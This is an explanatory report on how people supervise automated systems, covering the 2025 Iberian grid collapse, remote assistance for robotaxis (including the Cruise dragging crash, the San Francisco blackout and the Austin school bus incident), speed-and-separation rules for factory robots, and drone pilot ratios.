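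### The 2025 Iberian blackout: 27 seconds

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after half past twelve. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traced the collapse to a rapid rise in voltage.

Power plants disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. Some of those plants had been helping to hold the voltage down by absorbing *reactive power*, the part of the electrical flow that supports voltage but does no useful work. So each disconnection pushed the voltage higher and caused more plants to disconnect.

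The first large loss of generation in the final sequence came at 12:32:57, at a substation near Granada. Within 27 seconds, by 12:33:24, the whole system had collapsed. Automatic relays disconnected customers as the frequency fell, but this couldn't save the grid. Disconnecting customers is the standard defence against a shortage of generation, but it also tends to raise the voltage, so it was poorly suited to this failure.

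No approval step could have worked in those 27 seconds. An operator would have had to notice the first disconnection, understand that the danger was high voltage, choose a remedy and carry it out while conditions kept changing. Even an AI tool that found the right remedy immediately would have failed if it had to wait for a person to read it.

Operators did have some time before that. Unusual swings in power and voltage had appeared about half an hour earlier, and operators responded by changing the flow to France and reconnecting lines. These steps were a reasonable response to the swings and calmed them, but they also raised the voltage and left the grid closer to the problem that followed.

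A decision made the previous evening might have been more effective. The Spanish government's inquiry found that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled ten conventional plants to help control the voltage and didn't replace one that became unavailable. Red Eléctrica blamed plants that absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Whoever was right, an idle plant couldn't have helped once the voltage began its final rise. Marot and colleagues note that starting one can take a few hours.

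Equipment that could respond within seconds was already connected to the grid. Many wind and solar plants can adjust their reactive power automatically as the voltage changes, but Spanish rules at the time required most of them to keep it in a fixed proportion to their output. Spain's regulator approved a change to those rules in June 2025.

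## Driverless cars and the people who assist them remotely

Driverless cars, like power grids, divide decisions by how quickly they must be made. Software steers and brakes, because a person in another city would react too late. People handle questions that can wait longer, such as how to get around a blocked lane or whether a traffic light is really out. In *remote assistance*, a distant person answers a query from the car's software or gives it guidance, while the software continues to control the car's motion. In *remote driving*, the distant person controls the motion directly.

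Much of the public information about remote assistance comes from an inquiry by the US senator Edward Markey, who wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox in February 2026. All seven companies replied, though they left some questions unanswered. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares the assistants for Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should still reach safety by itself, for example by pulling off the freeway.

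### One request for help

If a Waymo car comes up behind a lorry blocking a narrow street and its software can't determine whether the lorry is about to move, the software sends a request to Waymo's assistants. It sometimes does this as an extra check even when it could confidently proceed.

The request goes to a remote assistant who is free and certified for that type of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether the car is empty or clean, while others call for a path around an obstacle. The assistant looks at the scene, enters an answer and then waits for a request from another car. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the car gets its answer within seconds on average.

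Meanwhile, the software keeps controlling the car, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before anyone answers. The software checks any path the assistant suggests against what the sensors detect at that moment, and can delay or reject it. In a video Waymo published, a car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make room, the assistant suggests merging again, and the car merges.

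This check works well when sensor data can show that the advice is wrong, as it did with the cyclist. It is much weaker when the car needs a person to interpret the scene. If the software can't determine whether a bus is picking up children, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

A driverless car handles routine driving without help from a remote assistant. But if the car won't move until an assistant answers, any delay holds up the car and everyone behind it.

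### Waymo advises, while Tesla can also drive

Waymo says it has never used remote driving, though it has built one tool that comes close. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained assistant can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

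Tesla, which has run robotaxis in Austin since June 2025, allows more:

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Usual help | Answers questions and suggests paths | Gives advice, changes the car's path, or sends commands such as a short nudge forward or back |
| Remote driving | None | As a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour |
| Where assistants work | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Texas and California |
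| Assistants on duty | About 70 | Not disclosed |

Tesla argues that remote driving lets it move a car out of a dangerous position without waiting for staff or the emergency services to arrive. This is a real advantage, since a stuck car can block a road for a long time.

The remote driver, however, steers by images that are slightly out of date. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 miles an hour, a car travels 1.3 metres in that time, and it travels further while the driver reacts. Tesla's speed limit keeps these distances fairly short.

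Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, counts five crashes by remote drivers in Tesla's reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. According to the German article *Crash mit Teslas Robotaxi* (2026), in the first crash that Tesla attributed to a remote operator, a Model Y hit a tree stump without major damage.

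Lambert also points out that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, which is expected because the data come from crash reports and leave out takeovers that moved a car safely. Five crashes would be alarming if there had been ten takeovers and much less so if there had been 10,000, but Tesla hasn't published the total.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of driverless cars, thinks companies make too much of the difference between assisting and driving. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that what matters is whether the car and its assistant are safe together. The difference matters for network delays, because a car that steers itself can cope with slow advice, but it matters less when the advice is wrong.

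### What the staffing figures leave out

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This ratio can't show how independent the cars are without data on how often they need help.

Two fleets can have the same supervision ratio even if the cars in one need help 48 times as often. Suppose both have 43 cars per assistant, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. In the first fleet, every car needs help twice an hour, as in the earlier queueing example, and the assistant is busy about 70% of the time. In the second, every car needs help once a day, so the assistant has about 22 minutes of work in 24 hours, and the company could run many more cars with the same staff.

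Markey asked seven companies how often their cars need remote help, and all of them refused to say. Waymo called the number a trade secret that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It also argued that a raw count of requests would be misleading, because the cars resolve most of them without an answer from a person. May Mobility said that companies don't measure these rates in a standard way, so the public couldn't compare them.

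These are reasonable objections to a raw count. But companies could instead publish how many answers per thousand miles changed what the car did, and how long cars spent waiting. Markey had asked what proportion of sessions altered the car's driving plan, and the companies didn't disclose that either.

Waymo's other figures set an upper limit on how much help its cars can be getting. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, while the cars make about 400,000 trips and drive 4 million miles. Even if every assistant were busy every second, each trip would get less than two minutes of human attention, or about 11 seconds per mile, which is too little for people to be driving the cars. But the figures don't establish how often the cars get help. If each answer takes 30 seconds, assistants could be giving one every three miles or one every 300 miles.

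Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was more open in 2023, when its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that its cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time in complex urban areas. The company reported about one session every four or five miles and one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Those figures imply that an assistant was busy between 30% and 80% of the time, so the workload could have been anywhere from comfortable to overloaded. The figures are weak evidence about today's cars because the software is now three years old and Cruise no longer runs robotaxis.

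Cruise withheld the duration of its cars' unexpected stops. City records showed that incidents lasted from minutes to hours, according to the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023).

How often cars need help matters more as fleets grow. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). At one assistant per 43 cars, that fleet would need about 465 assistants on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer, because software improvements have already reduced requests per mile. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary, so a shortage of assistants can directly limit its service.

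### Network delay is a small part of the wait

The companies were more willing to disclose network delays. Markey's office collected these figures for the time a message takes to travel one way:

| Company | Typical delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 | Not published |
| Waymo, assistants in the Philippines | 250 | Not published |
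| Nuro | 200 | Not published |
| Motional | 300 to the assistant, 80 back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not published | Not published |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey worries that slow connections could cause assistants to give outdated advice in dangerous situations, and criticises Waymo for being the only one of the seven companies to use assistants overseas. It acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance, as opposed to remote driving.

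For ordinary requests, the extra 100 milliseconds of delay when assistants work from the Philippines seems unimportant, because a person needs seconds to understand a scene and the software is supposed to avoid collisions without help. The wait for a free assistant can grow from seconds to many minutes, and the published delay figures don't include it.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her too, and then stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact. The car was programmed to pull out of the traffic lane after a side impact, so it drove on with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

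The car pulled over on its own, without requesting instructions from a person. Remote staff received an alert and video from the car, but it began moving again within seconds, before they could work out where the pedestrian was and intervene. Pulling over would have been a safe fallback after a different kind of crash, but here the car should have stayed where it was until a person had checked around and underneath it.

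What Cruise's staff knew mattered more after the crash. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate. In meetings with regulators that day, Cruise's representatives played a video of the crash but didn't mention the dragging. Connection problems probably prevented some regulators from seeing that part of the video clearly.

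California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and the company then stopped driverless operations across the country. It recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would remain stopped after a crash like this one. In 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work that December. The crash and the loss of the permits eventually led Cruise to shut down, according to iTiger's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*.

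The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe showed the danger of relying on a person who wasn't watching. In the Cruise crash, the software acted before a person could help. Making cars wait for human advice would prevent some crashes like that one, but it can also stop a large fleet.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it could proceed, and waited for an answer. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small.

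The first traffic signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable problems. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling some of them back because its own facilities had lost power. Around 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal and a backlog formed. Some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed most of it the next day.

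The cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The company hasn't published the number of requests, but the total workload alone may not explain the backlog. If every crossing had required a 30-second confirmation, that would have been 58 hours of work, which 70 assistants could finish in 50 minutes. The requests were probably bunched together, took much longer than usual to answer, or went to a small group of assistants with the right certification. The gridlock may also have produced many requests of other kinds.

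#### How many cars stopped

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, but that figure appears to count stoppages rather than cars. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and logged 1,593 stoppages. The commission defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo says the count may include some ordinary traffic delays.

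More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says the rest required manual retrieval, which fits the city's figure of at least 63. Some of the retrieved cars had already parked out of the way.

SFCTA reports that at least three driverless cars directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

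Waymo was too slow to respond that evening, both to its cars and to the city staff trying to move them. Staff called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's executives himself.

#### Whether the cars or the company failed

Koopman told Fortune that the software in the cars didn't seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't deal with so many requests at once, and said the company should have suspended the service as soon as the cars started having problems. Waymo explained that it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations and that the electricity company's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic.

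Suspending service earlier would probably have helped, but cars already on the road would still have had to cross dark intersections to park or return to their depots. Reducing how often the cars requested remote help was therefore at least as important as carrying fewer passengers.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith questions whether these cars had a proper safe fallback state. He argues that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, may not deserve its classification as highly automated. On this view, the car's design was also at fault, because a car that can't get an answer should be able to clear the intersection and park.

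Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking one another. When this happens, remote assistants need to answer requests in the right order, because a car in the middle of a jam can't move until the one in front does. A company that handles each request separately could waste its assistants' time on cars that are still blocked.

#### What Waymo changed

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there attribute dark signals to the outage and send fewer requests for confirmation. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo representatives described better training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

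Marking a region is sensible because the remote assistants had been answering much the same question at one intersection after another. A person can now make that judgment once for the whole area, which moves them from being in the loop to being in command. But a wrong judgment would also affect many cars at once.

The change should help most in another blackout. A different emergency, such as an earthquake that damages roads, could produce thousands of questions that have to be answered individually. Waymo would then need either more assistants or cars that can get out of the way without help. At the hearing, the company wouldn't say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, what its ratio of assistants to cars was, or when it would increase its capacity to respond.

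### The wrong answer in Austin

Three weeks after the blackout, a remote assistant gave the wrong answer to a query from a Waymo car. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop on a road like this one. This account follows the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

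An empty Waymo car approached the school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers passed the bus on the bus's side of the road. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver passed before the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the driver behind it followed, without a crash.

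The software had correctly stopped the car and sent the assistant the right question. The signals were still active, so the assistant could apparently have answered correctly. The NTSB hasn't yet determined why that didn't happen. Network delay seems an unlikely cause, because an image a fraction of a second old would have shown much the same scene. The overseas staffing that Markey criticised played no part.

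Markey's office argues, fairly, that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The sensors could confirm that the road ahead was clear, but the danger came from children who might step into it. The software had requested help because of its uncertainty about the bus, so it had no independent way to check the answer.

Waymo says that assistants who make a mistake lose their certification immediately and have to retrain. Retraining may improve that assistant's answers, but the car still depends just as much on the next assistant's. For a question like this one, where a wrong answer could kill a child, Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm a "No", or have the car wait until the bus retracts its stop arms. Waiting would usually take a minute or so.

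#### The software's own failures

Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses before this incident, and the company had attributed the problem to its software. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a defect that could make a car pass a stopped school bus after first slowing or stopping. It said it had finished updating the software on 17 November.

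The violations continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether the repair had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the regulator said most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update, and it will also examine their causes.

International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that the Austin school district recorded 19 violations. NHTSA hasn't published its total or said how many incidents involved an assistant, so the wrong answer on 12 January is weak evidence about what caused the others. Better software is needed if cars are passing buses without contacting an assistant, but if assistants are giving wrong answers, the cars need a better way to check them.

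The query doesn't establish that the repair failed, and the problem may since have become less common. Waymo says it has received no citations for school bus violations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). But a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and issues a ticket, so citations can fall for reasons other than better driving, including the summer holidays.

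### What the crash record adds

These failures should be weighed against Waymo's very strong crash record. By June 2026, its cars had been in 95% fewer serious crashes than the company estimates human drivers would have had. At the March hearing, Waymo put the reduction in San Francisco alone at 88%. Human drivers make similar mistakes too, and in Austin five of them passed the same bus.

The crash record also partly answers Koopman's question about whether the car and its assistant are safe together, because it reflects the effect of any crashes that assistants helped to prevent and any that their mistakes caused. Even if Waymo doesn't reveal how often assistants step in, the public can know that the combination has crashed much less often than human drivers do.

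Crash statistics leave out incidents without a collision, such as a driverless car delaying an ambulance or passing a stopped school bus. They also come mostly from ordinary days, when only a few cars need help at once and a remote assistant is free to respond.

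## Robots and drones: from one supervisor per machine to one for many

One person can supervise many machines only if each can wait safely for help, so how closely someone has to supervise a machine depends largely on how it stops. A driverless car that can't continue can usually pull over. Robots and drones vary much more in how safely they can stop. Cutting the power to a factory arm is usually harmless, but a drone that loses power falls.

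| Machine | Surroundings | Main danger to people | If it loses power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced industrial arm | Fixed, with people kept out | Crushing someone inside the fence | It stops, usually safely |
| Mobile warehouse robot | A known floor, but people and goods move | Running into someone | It stops, but may block an aisle |
| Humanoid robot | Varied, and often designed for people | Striking someone or falling on them | It may fall over |
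| Delivery drone | Open air, with the public below | Falling on someone or hitting an aircraft | It falls |

The supervisor of a fenced robot arm mostly clears jams and can take several minutes to arrive. But if the arm freezes while pinning someone, that person stays trapped, so rescuers need a way to move it. A warehouse robot can usually wait for help too, though it gets stuck in more ways because people keep rearranging its surroundings.

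A humanoid stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. An emergency stop that cuts the power can therefore make the robot fall on the person who pressed the button. The robot could crouch first, but this takes time and requires working balance software. Balance also depends on the ground, and Sharma and Pursiainen point out that legged robots may have to cope with sand, rock, snow and ice.

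Two Amazon delivery drones crashed during tests in Oregon in December 2024. Their lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, misread rain as the ground, so the drones stopped their propellers as if they had landed, while still more than 200 feet up, according to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025). A fall from that height takes about four seconds, so a remote pilot could have done little to help. A software update had made the sensors more susceptible to rain, so the drones' earlier record in wet weather was a poor guide to how the new version would behave.

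### A safety function instead of a watching person

Most factories put a fence around a robot, with a switch on the gate that stops the arm when someone opens it, so they don't pay anyone to stand beside the robot and press a stop button. The fence is optional under ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that a factory can instead use laser scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions, as long as these protect people from the risks.

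Engineers can estimate how often such a function will fail, and they grade it by "performance level". Level b allows up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours on average, and level d, which is common for industrial arms, allows up to one in a million hours. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 reserves the lighter requirements, usually level b, for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard. Nearly all industrial robots fall into the stricter class.

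Proving a failure rate this low for a learned model would take millions of hours of testing. A safety function is much simpler. It may consist of a scanner, a controller and a brake, and engineers can calculate its failure rate from data on those parts. The software that plans the robot's movements can then be much less reliable without endangering anyone, because the safety function can stop the arm whatever the software does.

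The standard describes three ways for people and robots to share a space. A person can guide the robot by hand, the robot can limit its force so that contact doesn't injure anyone, or it can slow down and stop as people approach, which engineers call *speed and separation monitoring*. This method came from an older specification, ISO/TS 15066, whose content is now in Part 2 of ISO 10218.

#### How far away a person has to be

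The robot must be able to stop before a person walking towards it can reach it. The *protective separation distance* is therefore:

*S* = *h*(*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *r* × *t*₁ + *b* + *m*

- *h* is the person's speed. Designers assume 1.6 metres a second if the system doesn't measure it.
- *r* is the robot's speed towards the person.
- *t*₁ is the time from detecting the person to starting to brake, and *t*₂ is the time the robot then needs to stop.
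- *b* is how far the robot travels while braking.
- *m* is a margin for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, and for how far someone can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them.

Suppose the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and an arm moving at 1 metre a second stops 0.3 seconds later. The person walks 0.64 metres in that time. The arm travels 0.10 metres before braking and 0.15 metres while braking. With a margin of 1 metre, mostly for an outstretched arm, the distance comes to 1.89 metres. If the robot always brakes equally hard, other speeds give these distances:

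| Robot speed (metres a second) | Person's travel | Robot's travel before braking | Robot's travel while braking | Margin | Total (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 2.92 |

A larger safety distance slows production because more people come within it and stay there longer. Suppose workers use an aisle 2.5 metres from the robot. At 2 metres a second, the robot has to stop for each of them. If 120 people pass every hour and each stop takes five seconds, including the restart, the robot loses ten minutes an hour, or 17% of its output. At 1 metre a second it never has to stop for them, but every movement takes twice as long. It is usually best to run the robot fast and slow it down only while someone is nearby.

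Faster sensors help too. At 2 metres a second, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 36 centimetres to the distance. A factory could get more work from the same robot by buying a faster scanner, without reducing anyone's protection.

This protects people from being hit by the robot, but it doesn't detect whether the robot is doing its job properly. Someone still has to deal with dropped parts and bad welds, but that person no longer has to react within a fraction of a second and can look after several robots.

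Part 2 is also limited because it does not cover places open to the public or hazards from the movement of robots on mobile platforms (ISO, 2025). A humanoid in a shop therefore needs other rules. The distance formula would also need to change, because it assumes a stopped robot stays where it is. If a humanoid 1.7 metres tall can topple when it stops, the distance should grow by roughly its height, from 1.89 to about 3.6 metres in the example. Few workplaces have that much room around every machine. A separate ISO project, 25785-1, covers robots that need active control to stay upright.

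### Humanoids can outrun people but still need help at work

In August 2026, humanoid robots beat human records in the 100 metres, the 1,500 metres and the high jump at a competition in Beijing. Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter* (2026) contrasts these results with the robots' slow entry into factories. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that people were still faster at factory work that month. A factory robot has to work for hours at a time and handle parts that slip, bend or arrive in the wrong place, whereas a race tests speed and balance for a few minutes on a clear track.

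The best recent figures come from trials in China, though the robot companies supplied them. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots from Aitu that separate pieces of fabric and position them for sewing. The robots separate the pieces successfully 97% of the time for one product category and one type of fabric. Aitu's general manager said the robots perform individual processes well but can't run a whole production flow without people.

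A robot with a 97% success rate may need a lot of supervision or very little, depending on how its failures are resolved. If it handles a piece of fabric every 15 seconds, it fails about seven times an hour. It may need no help if it can recover by trying again. If a worker has to spend 30 seconds fixing each failure, the fan-out formula gives about 17 robots per worker. If each fix takes two minutes, the number falls to about five.

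Supervision also affects whether the robot is worth buying. Aitu estimates that its robot could pay for itself in about 18 months. If the robot replaces one worker, but the estimate leaves out supervision that takes a quarter of another worker's time, the savings would fall by a quarter and the robot would take about 24 months to pay for itself.

Another company, PIABOT Robotics, reports that its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics manufacturer without an error. By the 3/*n* rule, this rules out only an error rate above about 0.13%. A robot that averaged nearly three errors a shift could still occasionally complete a shift without any. Some robots already outperform people at a narrow task. On another production line, a G2 tapped holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker.

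To plan staffing, a buyer would need to know how often a person stepped in and for how long, but none of these figures measures either. Research on robot training gives a rough idea, with the operator workload estimated in *Reverse to Advance* working out at about 1% to 3% of each robot's time. That estimate covers only a few laboratory tasks, and a factory or a home may be harder.

When a robot can't do a task on its own, a remote operator can sometimes take control and do it. When 1X began taking orders for its Neo home robot in October 2025, it planned to offer this for chores the robot hadn't learned. Remote operation also produces training data, but it occupies one person per robot for as long as it lasts. It also makes demonstrations hard to judge, because a video of a robot folding laundry looks much the same whether software or a person controls it.

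China's government wants to be able to deploy around 10,000 humanoid robots by the end of 2026. The programme would save very little labour if each robot needed its own supervisor. If each needed a person only 3% of the time, 10,000 robots would occupy an average of 300 people at any moment, which is affordable, though extra staff would be needed to limit how long robots wait for help.

### One pilot for many drones

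Drone delivery companies have reduced supervision further, even though drones are the hardest of these machines to stop safely. Each drone needs its own fallback, such as a planned route home, a place to land or a parachute. With these fallbacks in place, regulators have allowed one pilot to fly several drones, under conditions that vary widely.

Alphabet's drone company Wing started with two drones per pilot in Christiansburg, Virginia. In December 2021, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supported raising this to eight in its *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision*, which mainly assessed the environmental effects. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) allows the delivery company Zipline six drones per pilot in delivery operations, and another FAA certificate allows it ten at restricted sites. Australian approvals let one Wing pilot oversee up to 50 drones, according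 to Warwick's *Australia Leads Wing’s Latest Drone Delivery Expansion*.

| Approval | Drones per pilot | Some of the conditions or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Wing, Virginia, 2021 | 8 | For busy periods, with up to about 100 flights a day |
| Zipline deliveries, January 2025 | 6 | One operating area per pilot, a parachute on each drone, no flights over open-air crowds |
| Zipline restricted sites, November 2025 | 10 | Observers, an independent system for ending a flight, no paid deliveries |
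| Wing, Australia | 50 | A licensed pilot in charge |

Operators may reach the highest permitted ratio only at peak times. If each of Wing's 100 daily flights in Christiansburg lasted ten minutes and the service ran for ten hours, fewer than two drones would be in the air on average. The higher ratio would mainly let Wing meet a rush of orders without calling in more pilots.

The pilot may not be the only person supervising. The waiver lets the pilot fly drones out of sight, but at Zipline's restricted sites, visual observers must watch at least two miles of airspace around each drone for approaching aircraft. If a site needed four observers, five people would be supervising ten drones, or two drones per person.

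Zipline's delivery waiver restricts each pilot to one operating area at a time. This makes it easier for pilots to know the local obstacles and weather, but the company loses much of the benefit of pooling staff. UPS's drone company instead planned to move its pilots to a centre in Kentucky and run flights in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio from there, according to the FAA.

Many of the other conditions reduce the need for a pilot to react quickly. Zipline's drones follow routes that staff planned before the flight, and electronic boundaries keep them inside the permitted area. If a drone at a restricted site loses its connection, it follows a preset route to regain contact. Zipline must also ensure that a failure in one drone doesn't affect the others. This matters because a pilot who can handle an emergency in one drone may be unable to handle the same emergency in all ten.

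Australia's limit of 50 drones per pilot is far above the five to ten that professional pilots kept an overview of in the FleetScape experiment. Those pilots were inspecting buildings, though, while a delivery drone flies a planned route and should need attention only if something goes wrong. Even so, a pilot who spent ten seconds checking each of 50 drones would need more than eight minutes to check them all. The Australian regulator, CASA, assures the public in *Drone delivery services* that a licensed pilot is always "at the helm", but a pilot with 50 drones in the air is more like a dispatcher, and safety depends mostly on the drones themselves.

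### The US rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight

American companies still need individual permission to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight, and it can come with many conditions. Zipline's commercial approval had 95, according to FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries*. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, to make such flights routine.

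As of 3 December 2026, the FAA's final Part 108 rule had been under White House review since 10 July. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the law gives the agency until 7 December to issue it. The agency had already published its proposal 11 months late.

For companies that need a certificate, the proposal would replace the traditional pilot with an *operations supervisor*, who would be responsible for overall safety and security, and a *flight coordinator*, who would oversee flights. Companies would need a certificate for higher-risk operations, and the FAA counts a large fleet as one source of higher risk. A company that raised its supervision ratio to grow could then face closer scrutiny because of its size.

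Flight coordinators would give high-level commands through an automated system instead of steering the drone. According to DLA Piper (2025), industry groups objected that this effectively rules out manual control. Zipline's existing waivers allow manual flights when necessary. Manual control could occasionally save a drone whose software has misjudged a landing site. But someone who oversees dozens of drones will rarely have flown one manually in recent times, and would have to neglect the others while doing so. It would be more useful to give manual control to a specialist than to every coordinator.

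The most disputed part of the proposal is its right-of-way rules. Drones must currently yield to all other aircraft, which is one reason Zipline's restricted sites need observers. Under Part 108, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position electronically would sometimes have to yield to a drone, though not near airports, in the busiest airspace or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

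Aircraft that broadcast their positions could replace observers, much as a scanner replaces someone standing beside a factory robot. This works only for aircraft that carry the equipment. A pilot without it would have to yield to a small drone that is hard to see, and the drone would have no signal from the pilot's aircraft to detect. The case for dropping observers is therefore strongest where nearly every aircraft broadcasts, or where drones can reliably detect those that don't.

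### Two drones, one crane

Cranes don't broadcast their position. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt. This account is based on the NTSB's factual records as reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search site.

Amazon's ground crews normally scanned the area from rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday. That day they scanned at about 6:58 a.m. and found no obstacles. Between 7:30 and 8:00, workers put up a mobile crane about 1.25 miles from Amazon's site. The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane's operator estimated that the crane reached 197 feet.

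The first drone hit the crane at 9:49, and the operator stopped work. The second drone took off at 9:56, followed the same route, and arrived while the operator was still looking into the impact. Both drones fell to the ground, and a battery caught fire.

The NTSB's factual records don't give a probable cause, but they show a fairly clear weakness in the safeguards. Amazon relied on people to find new obstacles, and they looked only twice a day. A crane that went up half an hour after the morning scan could stand for about four hours before anyone checked again. The ground crew couldn't have spotted the crane by concentrating harder, because it wasn't up when they looked.

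The drones themselves didn't avoid the crane. Flying's *Amazon Prime Air Secures Key FAA Drone Delivery Approval* reports that Amazon had replaced human observers with remote pilots and a detect-and-avoid system, which did most of the observers' work. AVBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* reports that after the collisions, Amazon said it was confident that neither the drones nor their supporting technology had a fault, and changed its procedures to look for moving obstacles. The drones may have worked as designed, in which case the design didn't account for obstacles that the drones couldn't avoid and the ground crews couldn't find.

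The second crash should have been easier to prevent, because one drone had already failed partway along the route while the next was still on the ground. A rule that automatically held all departures on a route after a drone went missing would have given staff time to find out why. Such a rule would delay a few parcels, but it becomes more valuable as each pilot oversees more drones, because a busy pilot may not connect one lost drone with the next departure.

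Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the next day and planned to resume them the day after (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). In November 2026, another of its drones hit power lines and a garage in suburban Detroit, and federal regulators opened an investigation (Betz, 2026, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*). More frequent scans can catch a new crane, but they help less with power lines, which rarely move. A drone needs an accurate map or sensors that can detect a thin cable in time to avoid it.

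## Industrial plants, data centres and cloud services

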